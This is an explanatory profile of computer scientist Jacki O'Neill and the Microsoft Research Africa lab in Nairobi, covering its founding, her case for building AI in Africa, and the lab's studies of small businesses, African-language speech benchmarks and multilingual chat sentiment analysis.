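# Jacki O'Neill and Microsoft Research Africa in Nairobi

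## How did Jacki O'Neill come to found a Microsoft research lab in Nairobi?

Jacki O'Neill is a British computer scientist and the founding director of Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi, a lab that studies how people in Africa work and builds AI tools to suit them. She proposed the lab to Microsoft, got funding for it in March 2020 and moved to Kenya that September to set it up. The lab was called the Microsoft Africa Research Institute (MARI) until 2024.

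O'Neill works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. SIGCHI, the HCI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, chose her for its 2026 Societal Impact Award. Microsoft Research's *CHI 2026* lists the presentation for 14 April at the field's main conference, in Barcelona, and its *News & features* names financial inclusion among the areas that earned her the award. The award goes to mid-career and senior researchers, according to the University of Washington, where fellow 2026 recipient Jon Froehlich works.

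The story of the founding comes almost entirely from Microsoft's announcements and O'Neill's podcast interviews with ACM ByteCast (2024) and Microsoft Research (2024).

### From psychology to print shops

O'Neill grew up in Plymouth, a naval port in south-west England, where she saw the dockyard's decline take away the jobs that most boys on her street had expected to get. She says this is one reason her research has always been about work. Her school had one computer and only let pupils who had another at home study computing, so she studied psychology at Manchester. She graduated into a recession and found a job in the city's libraries. When the libraries began to digitise, her manager offered to fund a master's in library studies. O'Neill feared she would never leave libraries if she accepted, and won a funded place on a computing master's at Manchester instead. While working on her thesis,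 about a language for modelling medical knowledge, she decided that she did not want to sit in front of a screen all day either. She then combined psychology and computing in a doctorate in human-computer interaction.

During her doctorate, O'Neill learned ethnography, a research method that involves observing people at length in their own setting, in her case mostly at work. The kind she practises focuses on mundane activity, so researchers follow someone through a working day and record in detail how the job gets done. She told ACM ByteCast that interviews alone are not enough for design, because many difficulties are so routine that nobody would think to report them. She also criticised the office software of the time, which she thought reflected managers' theories of how to control workers and left out what the workers needed.

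Her first job in industrial research was at Xerox, which closed its Cambridge lab within six months of her arrival and offered her a post in Grenoble. There she studied call centres, photocopiers and print shops. The print shop studies are the most useful for understanding her later lab. According to *Seeing the Right Color* (2012), a book chapter on those studies, they followed complaints from Xerox customers that digital presses capable of excellent colour needed too much preparation and adjustment to deliver it. It was not clear why the presses needed so much work.

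In theory, the industry had already solved the problem. A screen makes colours from red, green and blue light, a press uses cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, and every device can produce its own range of colours. The standard remedy, colour management, attaches a profile to each file that specifies how to interpret its colours. Software converts those colours into a neutral colour space, then into values for the next device. If everyone along the chain follows the procedure, the print should match the screen as closely as the machines allow.

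O'Neill and her colleagues spent two years visiting print shops and design agencies in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, for two days to three weeks at a time. *‘Colour, it's just a constant problem’*, by Martin, O'Neill and colleagues, reports that no site followed the colour management procedure properly, not even a fine art museum. Most files reached the print shops without a colour profile, and print workers discarded the profiles that did arrive because they didn't trust them. Designers relied on printed swatch books, palettes that had printed well before, and print shops they trusted. Some chose pure cyan because a press can print it without mixing inks. Users couldn't really opt out of colour management, because the software kept translating colours even after they switched it off. One British agency was unknowingly using North American default settings.

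O'Neill's short explanation is that colour management is a technical system, whereas printers and designers think about colour visually. *Colour management is a socio-technical problem*, her paper from the same research, makes this its central point: designers build up a practical, visual understanding of colour, but the system requires them to treat it in the abstract. Martin and colleagues put at least as much weight on confusing menus, a lack of technical knowledge and the number of separate firms that had to keep to one strict procedure as on this mismatch. Photographers presumably think visually too, yet they were the most likely to use colour management. They differed from the others in that fewer people handled their files.

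On either reading, a more accurate algorithm would not have helped. O'Neill took some of the company's colour technologists on the visits, and she recalls one of them concluding that ten years of work on better algorithms had been misdirected. The technologists turned to letting people adjust colour in ordinary language.

O'Neill came to Africa by way of India. Xerox opened a research centre there in 2009, and she volunteered to help. After stays in Chennai and Bangalore, she ended up building its ethnographic team. In Europe, where the usual goal was efficiency, she had constantly had to justify making work better for call-centre staff, but nobody asked her for such a justification when she worked among people on low incomes in India.

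She then joined Microsoft Research India in Bangalore. She considered its Technology for Emerging Markets group about the best in the world at information and communication technology for development (ICT4D), a research field concerned with poorer communities and countries. One of her projects there, on financial inclusion, lasted about five years. She worked with Bangalore's auto-rickshaw drivers on technology to help them understand their loans, and reached them through an organisation that worked with their wives. She believes researchers need someone the community already trusts to introduce them if they are to learn what people want help with.

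### The pitch, and two launch dates

O'Neill thinks she told colleagues when she left Xerox that she would set up a research centre in Africa, though she didn't yet know how. She wanted to do this partly because her children are Cameroonian and the family had long planned to live in Africa. She also saw Africa as a gap in Microsoft's research portfolio, since the company had labs in the United States, Britain, India and China.

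In 2019 Microsoft was setting up the Africa Development Centre (ADC), a pair of software engineering centres in Nairobi and Lagos. (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft now plans to close part of the Nairobi centre.) O'Neill had no contacts at either centre. She made a short slide deck proposing a research group inside them and talked about it to everyone she could, including visitors to the India lab. She revised the pitch based on their advice.

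At the end of February 2020, O'Neill went from an event in Barcelona to Nairobi and then Lagos to meet the heads of the two centres and decide which should host the institute. She chose Nairobi, where Jack Ngare, who ran the centre, was enthusiastic about having researchers in the building. The funding came through in March. She told Microsoft Research that she might not have got it two weeks later, because by then everyone knew how bad the pandemic was going to be. Microsoft announced the institute on 30 July 2020, with O'Neill as director, and she moved in September.

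Some reports date the launch to 2022 because Microsoft formally opened the institute that year, though it had created it in 2020. On 24 March 2022 the ADC opened new offices in Dunhill Towers, on Nairobi's Waiyaki Way, with President Uhuru Kenyatta among the guests, according to Business Today's *Microsoft launches Nairobi Africa Development Centre office*. Microsoft presented the research institute at the same event, where its chief scientist, Jaime Teevan, said that a research centre in Africa offered the market home-grown solutions, according to ITWeb Africa's *Microsoft launches tech research facility in Nairobi*. Kenyan media treated the institute as new, and Microsoft still called it new in a video posted in April. But Microsoft also said at the opening that O'Neill had already assembled a team, which had finished its first project, on small and medium-sized businesses.

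Microsoft's 2022 press release called the institute "the first on the continent" in its opening lines and "its first on the continent" further down. The broader claim is wrong, because IBM had opened a research lab in Nairobi in 2013 and Google an AI lab in Accra, Ghana, in 2019. The narrower claim, which HapaKenya's *Microsoft launches a research institute in Nairobi* (2022) repeated as "the company's first", is Microsoft's statement about itself. O'Neill has been less categorical. She said in one interview that there had been no Microsoft research in Africa before, and in the other that there had been "very little".

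### An applied lab beside the engineers

Microsoft's original mission for the institute, in 2020, was mainly to learn how technologies such as cloud computing and AI were helping to solve local problems, and to use those findings to influence products. By the opening in 2022, O'Neill described a more active mission, to "understand, build and deploy innovative cloud and AI technologies" that would solve problems in Africa at scale and also improve work, health and society globally. She told Microsoft Research that everything the lab does has to be relevant worldwide, and that researchers who are African and based in Africa can help Microsoft make better products for everyone.

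Microsoft named work, health and society as the lab's three areas at the start. For work, it promised to study African businesses and design products for their "non-traditional organisational structures". By 2022 the plans included language technology for Swahili and for Sheng, an urban Kenyan slang, and research on how AI might extend healthcare beyond the clinic. The areas overlap. O'Neill regards a health project as a workplace project because the person who uses the technology is typically a nurse or another health worker.

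She describes MARI as an applied research centre. Its staff work on the immediate needs of Microsoft's products and on questions one to five years ahead, and they use advances from labs that do longer-term research. Because the work is applied, she wanted MARI inside an engineering centre, close to the people who build the software.

From the outset, the team included machine-learning researchers, data scientists, HCI researchers with a background in social science, designers and software engineers, all of them local, according to O'Neill. Early members included Kagonya Awori, Samuel Maina, Maxamed Axmed and Millicent Ochieng, who are credited with her in *Introducing the Microsoft Africa Research Institute (MARI)*. Microsoft also awarded PhD fellowships to three students at African universities in 2022 and to three more in 2023. According to Microsoft Research (2024), the 2022 awards were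 its first fellowships for doctoral students at African universities.

O'Neill admits that such a team is hard to run. Its members use different technical languages and misunderstand one another, and she asked job candidates whether they could bear to have people from other fields criticise their ideas. She argues that the trouble is worthwhile because no single discipline can do the whole job. One example is the data divide, the unequal presence of regions, languages and cultures in the data on which AI models are trained. Fieldworkers can find out how it hampers a small business, but they cannot repair a model. Machine-learning researchers can try out remedies, and engineers and designers have to turn these into something people can use. The lab's engineers therefore go along on field studies, much as the colour technologists did at Xerox. O'Neill thinks designers should also be involved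 while AI models are being developed, because by the time they see a model, its developers have often made the decisions that determine what users can do with it.

O'Neill insists that MARI is "not an ICT4D research center". Her objection to the label dates from her years in Bangalore. She had designed technology for low-paid workers in Europe and the United States and was doing the same in India, but only the Indian work counted as development. She could find no good reason for the distinction and went back to calling all of it workplace technology. She kept the emerging-markets group's principle that technology solves nothing by itself and is useful when it helps people who are already working on a problem.

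The lab therefore works on problems that are important to both Africa and Microsoft. This gives the company a reason to pay for the research, and O'Neill is open about hoping to help Microsoft's small African market grow. She also wanted the company to value the lab enough for it to exist without her. The drawback is that the lab's remit excludes problems that are very important in Africa but unimportant to Microsoft.

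### A new name in 2024

In May 2024 MARI became part of Microsoft Research and was renamed Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi. The lab's current web page dates from 15 May, and on 16 May Microsoft Research added a note about the new name to its interview with O'Neill.

Microsoft Research wrote that the move reflected "the important foundational work the team does", that the mission remained the same, and that the lab would keep research and product close together. The word "foundational" fits a little awkwardly with O'Neill's description of an applied centre in an interview published a few months earlier. But it is poor evidence that the research itself had changed, because Microsoft had also promised "foundational research" in its July 2020 announcement.

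## Why does O'Neill say that AI must also be researched and built in Africa?

O'Neill thinks that AI built only in rich countries will serve Africa badly even after it learns African languages, because it will still lack African knowledge and won't suit the way people there work. She made most of this case in 2024, in the two podcast interviews and a June talk at Microsoft Research Forum, the company's series of online talks. O'Neill's *Keynote* is the fullest version. It deals with generative AI, which produces text, images or speech, and especially large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text.

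### The data divide

In the talk, O'Neill described several ways AI can leave people behind. The older digital divide is about whether people have devices, know how to use them and benefit from using them. Generative AI adds the questions of who gets to create AI and benefit from it, and who has the computing power to build and run it. It also raises the question she concentrated on, which is whose languages and knowledge the training data contain.

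The vast majority of training data comes from the English-speaking global North, and O'Neill says this gives AI both a language problem and a knowledge problem. The language problem is better known. Africans speak well over a thousand languages, but OpenAI declared only four of them in GPT-3's training data, according to *AI and the Future of Work in Africa White Paper* (O'Neill, Marivate, Glover and colleagues, 2024). The white paper came out of a workshop that O'Neill helped organise in Nairobi in November 2023. Different groups of participants wrote its chapters, so not every opinion in it is necessarily hers.

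Even if models became fluent in African languages, they would still lack knowledge about Africa. O'Neill told Microsoft Research that the organisations that collect data on Africa have produced plenty about poverty, disease and forced migration, but little about the continent's stories, creativity, wealth and innovation. She expected models to get quite good eventually even at smaller languages such as Luo, which is spoken around Lake Victoria. But if a model only translates English content into Luo, she said, "that's not necessarily what we want". According to the white paper's chapter on workers, much African material is oral or undigitised, and the material that does reach the models often reflects the views of development agencies and foreign universities.

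She told ACM ByteCast that academics had paid far less attention to this regional bias than to bias about gender or occupation, although people in Africa knew it well. Her examples in the June talk included a lawyer who asked an AI tool about Kenyan law and got American references.

The data divide is very likely a large part of why small African businesses were having difficulties with generative AI, though O'Neill went too far in the ByteCast interview when she blamed it for all of them. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo et al., 2026), she and three colleagues from the lab write that their interviews cannot show whether training data caused the failures, and call it only a plausible factor. Those interviews, from 2023, seem to be the ones behind her earlier remarks. The indirect evidence is fairly good, though. They cite earlier research which found that outsiders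 produce much of the online content tagged to a particular place, and that volunteer-written reference works cover rural areas thinly. Models that learn from the web probably inherit these gaps.

### Safeguards, fieldwork and phones

O'Neill's second reason concerns the safeguards that companies build into AI. Her team was helping the Microsoft group introducing Copilot, the company's AI assistant, in more languages. She told Microsoft Research that much of responsible AI depends on language, so developers can't just translate an English list of words. They have to find the right words in each language and then think about tone. She didn't say what the lists were for, but they presumably contain terms that a filter should catch. A translated list would miss local insults and might block harmless words. This is a good reason to employ people who know the languages well, but some of them could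 do the job outside Africa.

Her third reason, which she gave on ACM ByteCast, is that researchers who work in different settings come across new problems and see familiar ones differently. She thinks innovation depends on this. For example, the lab found that small African businesses rely heavily on personal relationships, so it asked how a business could make more use of data without weakening those relationships. O'Neill thinks the answer would be useful anywhere. She also noticed that many small businesses deal with customers by chat. A language model could turn those messages into records of information that the business would otherwise lose.

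O'Neill's print shop studies had already shown that fieldwork can overturn engineers' assumptions, but she did them in Europe, so they support having researchers in many different places, including Africa. She makes a similar point herself when she says, "Everything shouldn't just be built in the global north."

Finally, O'Neill hopes that conversational and voice interfaces will bring AI to people who have only a phone. Many small businesses don't employ an accountant or a designer, and she imagines them having one "in their pocket". She told Microsoft Research that this was an opportunity to leapfrog, or skip a stage of development, because anyone with a mobile phone could have a powerful office tool. Voice interfaces could also help people who don't work at desks. Nurses she studied in India asked to spend less time on documentation and more on nursing, and speech technology might let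 them record a patient's vital signs as they work.

There are large obstacles, and the white paper describes many of them. Outside North Africa, people on the continent pay disproportionately high prices for mobile data. The white paper cites an estimate by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that 348 million people in Africa have no access to a phone that can use the internet. Women have poorer access than men. O'Neill said in her talk that some health and farming services work on basic phones without a data connection, but that speech models lag behind text models and often fail when speakers mix languages. Voice will therefore help only if someone builds speech technology that works with African languages and accents.

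### Supporting workers

O'Neill bases her arguments on a view of work that she applies to Britain and the United States as much as to Africa. She wants technology to complement people's skills and help others value those skills, whether someone is composing a symphony or driving a boda-boda (motorcycle taxi). She objects to workplace surveillance and to gig-work platforms that companies design around their own needs rather than their workers'.

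She told ACM ByteCast that this made her hesitant about some plans for generative AI in health care. Almost every country has too few health workers, and she thought using AI to amplify their work was a good vision. But she said it would not be progress if people in the global North could see a doctor while people in the global South had to rely on generative AI. She preferred the example of an augmented-reality project in Ghana, where a team of specialist plastic surgeons visits a hospital for a couple of weeks a year. The system lets them hold consultations remotely before and after the trip, so they can spend the visit operating and teaching local colleagues. Patients also better understand what the operation will involve.

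For some patients, the alternative to an AI system is no doctor at all, which makes her warning hard to apply. Her principle gives health services a goal, but it doesn't settle whether a clinic without a doctor should use the AI in the meantime.

O'Neill also thinks rich countries automate too much. Her examples were shops without assistants and the plans to close railway ticket offices in Britain. Such changes are worst for disabled and elderly people, but she believes they make daily life worse for everyone, because chatting briefly with a cashier or bus driver is good for wellbeing. This benefit is easy to ignore because it is hard to measure. She hopes that designers in Africa can take social relationships into account from the beginning and that other regions will then benefit too.

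In a 2024 newspaper column, *Navigating AI revolution to advance Africa's labour landscape*, O'Neill called job displacement a possible consequence of AI for Africa and recommended education, retraining and better policy. The white paper is more ambitious. Its chapter on workers calls for unions and workers' collectives to negotiate how employers use AI, and suggests that productivity gains could shorten working hours without reducing pay. Other chapters cover misinformation, hate speech, surveillance by despotic governments and the exploitation of Africans who label training data. The white paper also says that debates about general AI and "hypothetical AI sentience" feed people's worries about their jobs.

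### Has her position changed since 2024?

O'Neill's stated goal has barely changed. According to *AI for Africa's Future*, by Ochieng, Wamburu and colleagues, she gave the opening remarks at a seminar in the lab's series in April 2025, under the title "Building Globally Equitable Generative AI Models and Tools". In March 2026 her Microsoft Research staff profile, *Jacki O'Neill*, gave the lab's aim as "multi-lingual, multi-cultural, safe AI". By September Microsoft Research had changed the wording to human-centred AI that is "linguistically and culturally appropriate".

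O'Neill now expects less from access to AI. In early 2024 she said that generative AI went some way towards democratising AI because anyone could use it, and that small businesses were finding "massive productivity gains". In October 2026 Abdulhamid and colleagues wrote that access alone was not enough. They ask whether workers can produce locally credible work that they can answer for, without spending too much time on checking or taking too much risk. The gains people reported depended on this extra work. O'Neill had already included results in her 2024 account of the digital divide, so the paper sharpens her position more than it reverses it. But it describes the tools less favourably, based on how they performed in 2023.

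### Who would control the data and the models?

A lab in Nairobi gives African researchers some influence over what Microsoft studies and builds, but it doesn't give them or any African institution ownership of the models. Microsoft also decides whether to stay, and allAfrica has reported that the company plans to close part of the surrounding engineering centre.

African scholars have made a broader version of this criticism for years. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western technology companies resemble colonial powers in their wish to dominate, and that imported AI holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. The white paper cites her essay and raises some of the same concerns. It warns that generative AI could become "the next extractive industry", taking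 data from Africa much as other industries have taken raw materials. It leaves open whether developers should add African data to models from the global North or build separate models in Africa. Separate models, or African add-ons to existing ones, are one possible way to credit and pay the people who supply the data. The paper also points to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that has developed a way for indigenous communities to keep control of their data.

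O'Neill told ACM ByteCast that one of her team had suggested building African models. But she also told Microsoft Research about a project with the Indian government to collect data from every region of India and use it to train OpenAI's models. She thought this "would be really cool" and wondered whether African countries could do the same. That would probably make the models better for Africans, but it would also be close to the extraction that the white paper warns about unless the contributors had rights over the data and a share of the proceeds.

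Others would judge a project by who can switch it off. In *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, Vota (2026) considers AI "Made in Africa" when it runs on a worker's own phone and no directive from Washington can disable it. By that test, the lab's location doesn't matter, although its research on AI for cheap devices might help. In *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*, Vota (2026) also argues that a single country has no leverage over a giant cloud company, but twenty negotiating together might.

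The white paper calls for decent pay and conditions for the people who label data. Adio-Adet Dinika goes further and says that they should have more say in how AI is designed and regulated, according to the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Adio-Adet Dinika, Ph.D, on “The African Innovators Series”* (2026). O'Neill says that designers should start from the perspective of the people doing the work, and Dinika's position is that principle applied to the workers who help make the AI.

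AI research in Africa also happens outside corporate labs. The white paper describes grassroots groups such as Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa as more prominent in African AI than big companies. In O'Neill's field, Elmimouni, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) found in *From Periphery to Presence* that Africa-led publications had increased since 2020, despite limited capacity and resources. According to Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026), participants in a conference of African scholars and researchers argued that building local research capacity should itself be a goal of AI governance, along with tackling market concentration and sharing the economic benefits. A Microsoft lab can help build capacity by training and employing researchers, but it's much less likely to help with market concentration.

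### Equity and Microsoft's market

O'Neill hopes to increase Microsoft's sales in Africa, but she told Microsoft Research that she doesn't see the lab's success as "only being about growing the African market". When the ByteCast interviewer called Africa an emerging market, she replied that true sustainable development might mean no longer "viewing everything as a market", then set the point aside. Later in the interview, she told young researchers that industry lets them influence products that reach millions of people, but gives them less control over what goes into those products.

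The two aims are compatible in much of the lab's work. If Copilot works properly in Swahili, more people can use it and Microsoft can sell it to more customers. The aims conflict when the people who need a tool can't pay for it, or speak a language with too few customers. The white paper says that paid AI subscriptions are likely to be unaffordable for many African workers. An independent African model might improve equity but reduce Microsoft's sales. O'Neill's reply is reasonable as a statement of intent, but she doesn't say which aim should take priority in such cases, and that decision would not be hers alone.

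### Would larger models be enough?

O'Neill's own talk contains the best evidence against the need for local labs. Her team had given up on a project to analyse chat messages that mixed English, Swahili and the slang Sheng, because the best specialised multilingual models did badly even after fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task). The project became feasible again when OpenAI released GPT-4, a general-purpose model from the United States. GPT-4 handled mixed languages, abbreviations and emojis much better, though it made more mistakes with Sheng.

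Results on standard tests were less encouraging. O'Neill said in the talk that specialised models had beaten large language models on them in 2023, and that African languages still lagged behind English. Abdulhamid and colleagues write that performance still varied considerably between African languages, citing two benchmarks from 2025, one by Jessica Ojo and colleagues and IrokoBench by David Adelani and colleagues. (IrokoBench is only partly independent of the lab, since Millicent Ochieng is among its authors.) Both benchmarks are older than today's leading models, so they can't show how large the gap is now. GPT-4's success suggests that at least the more widely spoken languages will need less and less special treatment, as O'Neill expected.

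O'Neill argues that gaps in knowledge will remain a problem after language stops being one. A larger model can't learn a court ruling or an oral history that nobody has put into its data. It could look some of this up using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. O'Neill said in the talk that neither this nor fine-tuning was likely to work well unless developers designed for diverse contexts from the beginning, but she offered no test of the claim. In the 2026 paper, Abdulhamid and colleagues are more hopeful about a similar approach. They suggest letting workers supply their own sources, such as a scanned court case, and restricting the AI's answers to those sources. They also want systems to tell users at the start when they can't meet a local requirement, because one business owner had paid for a month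 before giving up.

A company without an African lab could build both features and pay for African data, perhaps through Masakhane, a community of researchers that creates datasets in African languages. But it would still need someone to discover that the Kenyan ruling was missing and that a lawyer in Nairobi needed it. Better models weaken O'Neill's argument about language much more than her argument for fieldwork.

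## What has the lab studied, and what has it found?

Most of the lab's published research consists of interviews with people in small businesses and tests of how well AI models handle African languages. O'Neill is the last author of most of the papers discussed here, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. She isn't an author of the paper on PazaBench, the lab's benchmark for speech recognition.

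### How Kenyan businesses went digital

For its first project, the lab studied 40 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya between April and June 2021 to learn how they had coped with the pandemic. The sample included Microsoft customers and non-customers, and covered physical workers as well as people who work with information.

Awori, Allela and colleagues (2022), in *It's only when somebody says a tool worked for them*, found that these businesses had adopted technology reactively, as opportunities came up, and collectively. As the title suggests, people trusted a tool once they heard it had worked for someone else. Relationships also shaped how businesses started, grew and kept going. The researchers call this social texture "socio-tecture".

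A company that designs software for one customer at a time will misjudge what is holding that customer back if businesses change their software only when the people around them do. But some businesses had more influence than others, and those that prompted others to go digital were the least like ordinary small firms in the sample. According to Microsoft's *Digital Transformation of SMBs in Africa*, they belonged to larger conglomerates and had their own IT departments.

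In *Social by Nature*, Ankrah, Awori and colleagues (2025) returned to socio-tecture to consider how people and AI might work together. They write that Kenyan businesses went digital differently from European and North American ones. This is plausible, but small firms everywhere rely on recommendations to some extent, and research on Kenyan firms alone can't show how large the difference is.

### Generative AI in small businesses

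In 2023 the lab went back to small businesses to study how they were using generative AI. Between July and October, Abdulhamid and colleagues interviewed 27 people, 18 in Kenya and nine in Nigeria, from 21 businesses. Twelve were owners or founders, and seven worked at the same Kenyan law firm. O'Neill joined a few interviews but did not help code the transcripts.

Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, which was then less than a year old. To qualify, participants had to have used generative AI at work at least three times a week for six months. The study therefore can't show how common AI was in such businesses, and it would have missed anyone who had tried the tools and given up on all of them.

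The main gain was a quicker first draft. A financial consultant said work that normally took two hours now took 30 or 40 minutes. A trainer in the power industry had AI write 25 exam questions with answers, and said clients who expected work in three days were getting it in three hours. A sales lead with dyslexia answered most emails with ChatGPT's help and felt more professional as a result. One lawyer wanted to ask a client for fees that were four months late without sounding rude. These are people's own accounts, and nobody timed the work.

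Then they had to check the draft. The researchers call the work of making a document safe to send to a client "release work". At the law firm, a librarian compared legislation with the official Gazette. One consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools to see whether their answers matched. The sales lead clicked on ChatGPT's references, found only dead links, and had to look for real sources in case a client challenged the claims. Some people kept confidential figures out of the tools. The researchers didn't measure how long all this took, so the net time saving is unknown.

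Several of the failures had little to do with Africa, such as dead links, invented references and a version of ChatGPT whose knowledge stopped in September 2021. Others were local, and the data divide would best explain these. An image generator gave a Black hiker what the user called "white man's hair", and a voice-cloning tool gave a Kenyan founder a British or American accent. Someone at the law firm asked for the Meru people's creation story and got a different version after each correction.

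People dealt with these problems by adding local details to their prompts or rewriting the results. Some stopped mixing languages and wrote to the AI in English. The researchers held all the interviews in English, so they may well have heard about fewer language problems than there were.

The tools have improved a lot since 2023, and Abdulhamid and colleagues warn against treating their results as a test of current models. The need for release work will probably outlast the particular errors, because a lawyer is still responsible for a document even if AI drafted it well. The researchers suggest that AI tools mark every factual claim as sourced or unverified, and produce a record of the evidence that a worker can send with the document.

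O'Neill's other large project on work was the 2024 white paper, which Microsoft Research says she led with the African Union and Oxford University. The paper's warnings are expert judgements supported by other people's research. Neither of the lab's business studies tested the paper's policy proposals.

### Speech recognition in African languages

The lab's work on speech came out of Project Gecko, in which Microsoft Research and the development organisation Digital Green built AI tools for farmers in Africa and India. Their field teams found that speech software often couldn't recognise local languages and misunderstood non-Western accents. In February 2026 the lab's Paza project released three speech recognition models for Swahili, Dholuo (Luo), Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali.

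The three Paza models are versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's MMS and OpenAI's Whisper with extra training. According to Microsoft Research's *Paza*, farmers tried early Kikuyu and Swahili versions on mobile phones and told the team which mistakes were most disruptive. The team used their comments in the next round of training. Microsoft Research reports that all three models transcribe more accurately than the originals. It credits O'Neill as one of 17 researchers on the project.

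The lab also built PazaBench, a public leaderboard that compares speech recognition models. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 39 African languages, using 199,438 recorded utterances from six public collections. The recordings include conversations, broadcasts and people reading aloud.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. The character error rate does the same with individual characters. Suppose a farmer says "mvua itanyesha kesho asubuhi", Swahili for "it will rain tomorrow morning", and the software writes "itanyesa" for "itanyesha". One word in four is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%. But only one character out of 28 is missing, counting spaces, so the character error rate is about 4%.

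The character error rate is useful for languages like Swahili, which pack a lot of meaning into a single word, because a reader can often understand a slightly misspelt one. It can also understate serious errors. If the software wrote "haitanyesha", the farmer would read that it will not rain, but the character error rate would be only 7%. The word error rate would still be 25%.

The table gives median results across languages for some of the models Muchai and colleagues tested. Speed is the number of seconds of speech a model transcribes in one second.

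| Model | Character errors | Word errors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Omnilingual, largest version | 9% | 34% | 7.5 |
| Meta Omnilingual, small fast version | 16% | 54% | 639 |
| Meta MMS | 16% | 52% | 304 |
| Paza, built on Phi-4 | 46% | 96% | 40 |
| Paza, built on Whisper | 62% | 96% | 62 |
| OpenAI Whisper (large-v3-turbo) | 74% | 97% | 162 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 85% | 123% | 27 |

(An error rate can exceed 100% because the software may add words that nobody said.)

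Meta's Omnilingual models did best by a wide margin, but even the most accurate version got about a third of the words wrong in a typical language. The small version was 85 times faster but got more than half the words wrong. Muchai and colleagues ran every model on a powerful data-centre processor, so a developer can't tell from the speeds how well any of them would run on a farmer's phone.

The two Paza models in the table did better than their original versions but much worse than Omnilingual. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, since the lab trained them for six languages and the table covers 39. It is little help in deciding which model a Kikuyu speaker should use. The results don't include the third Paza model, which builds on Meta's much stronger MMS.

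Microsoft Research presents PazaBench as a way to find out where local models beat those with wider coverage, and as early evidence for "African‑centric innovation". Overall, the models with wider coverage are well ahead, which weakens the case for building separate speech models in Africa. The results do give more reason to test models there, because an average dominated by large languages would hide how much performance varies. Some models may have trained on the same public recordings that the benchmark uses, which would inflate their scores.

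Across all 52 models, the median character error rate was 96% for Afroasiatic languages, such as Amharic, Arabic and Hausa, and 67% for the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba. Muchai and colleagues think non-Latin scripts are a major reason for the difference. A model trained only on English will presumably write Amharic in Latin letters and get almost every character wrong, even if it recognizes the sounds correctly. When they excluded the 19 English-only models, the difference between families shrank slightly. Oromo, an Afroasiatic language that uses the Latin alphabet, was among the ten languages with the fewest errors, which also suggests that script matters.

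SimbaBench, a 2025 project with a leaderboard and data from 61 African languages, preceded PazaBench, which O'Neill's profile says she co-created. Microsoft Research is therefore wrong to call PazaBench the first speech recognition leaderboard for low-resource languages, and the similar claim in O'Neill's profile about African languages is also wrong. Muchai and colleagues themselves cite SimbaBench and make the more limited claim that earlier benchmarks didn't assess accuracy and speed together across different types of model. Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard* has since grown to 61 languages and 53 models.

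The benchmark doesn't yet test background noise or speech that switches between languages. Both are part of everyday life for the farmers who tried Paza, and the lab's research on written chat suggests that mixed language could be a serious problem.

### Chat messages in Swahili, English and Sheng

In 2023 Millicent Ochieng and Maxamed Axmed from the Nairobi team worked with Microsoft Research India on large comparisons of language models. Ochieng contributed to MEGA and its successor, MEGAVERSE, and Axmed to MEGAVERSE only. O'Neill didn't co-author either. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies as evidence that models handled languages like Swahili much less well than English, and that in languages with little data, the largest models often outperformed smaller ones.

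Such comparisons rely on standard test questions, which don't resemble the messages people write to their friends. For *Beyond Metrics*, Ochieng, O'Neill and their colleagues used real messages from two WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements. A medical facilitator moderated the groups. An earlier health research project had collected the messages with the participants' consent and removed their names. Members switched between English, Swahili and Sheng, often within one message, and used many emojis and abbreviations.

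The researchers had seven models label 3,719 messages as positive, negative or neutral and explain each choice. They hoped AI could eventually alert the facilitator to negative messages. Mistral-7b, a small open model, got the best overall score, just ahead of GPT-4.

The overall score is a poor guide to which model would help a facilitator. Human annotators labelled 94% of the messages neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be right 94% of the time. Mistral-7b did best on neutral messages, but GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo were better at finding the rare negative ones, which were mostly in Swahili or a mixture of languages.

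Ochieng, who knows the languages in the chats, then read the models' explanations for 261 messages and analysed them with O'Neill. One message was "Kama hauko shule shindaapo", or "If you are not in school, stay there". In context it was a put-down, telling someone who wasn't in school to keep out of the discussion. GPT-4 translated it correctly but classed it as neutral advice. Llama-2-70b correctly labelled it negative, but only because it misinterpreted the message as saying that school was closed. A facilitator who saw only the labels would have missed this mistake and trusted Llama-2-70b over GPT-4.

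In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues went back to the same chats, this time with a partner at Lancaster University as well as the University of Washington. O'Neill was again the last author. Two Kenyans in their early twenties labelled 6,197 messages and agreed on all but 76. They labelled about a quarter of the agreed messages positive or negative, compared with 6% in the earlier test. The earlier test left out very short messages, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The labels seem to depend a lot on how researchers define sentiment and explain it to the labellers.

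On the agreed messages, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B both had an F1 score of 0.90, and Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.89. A model scores 1 if it finds every message of a given type without false alarms. But human reviewers and an AI judge both rated Mistral-7B's explanations the worst.

Next, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite positive messages as negative ones and vice versa, such as changing "I like your idea" to "I dislike your idea". GPT-4 scored 0.98 on the rewritten messages, while Gemma 3 fell from 0.94 to 0.47 and Llama 3 from 0.78 to 0.35. Ochieng and colleagues conclude that the open models generalise poorly when the sentiment of a message changes.

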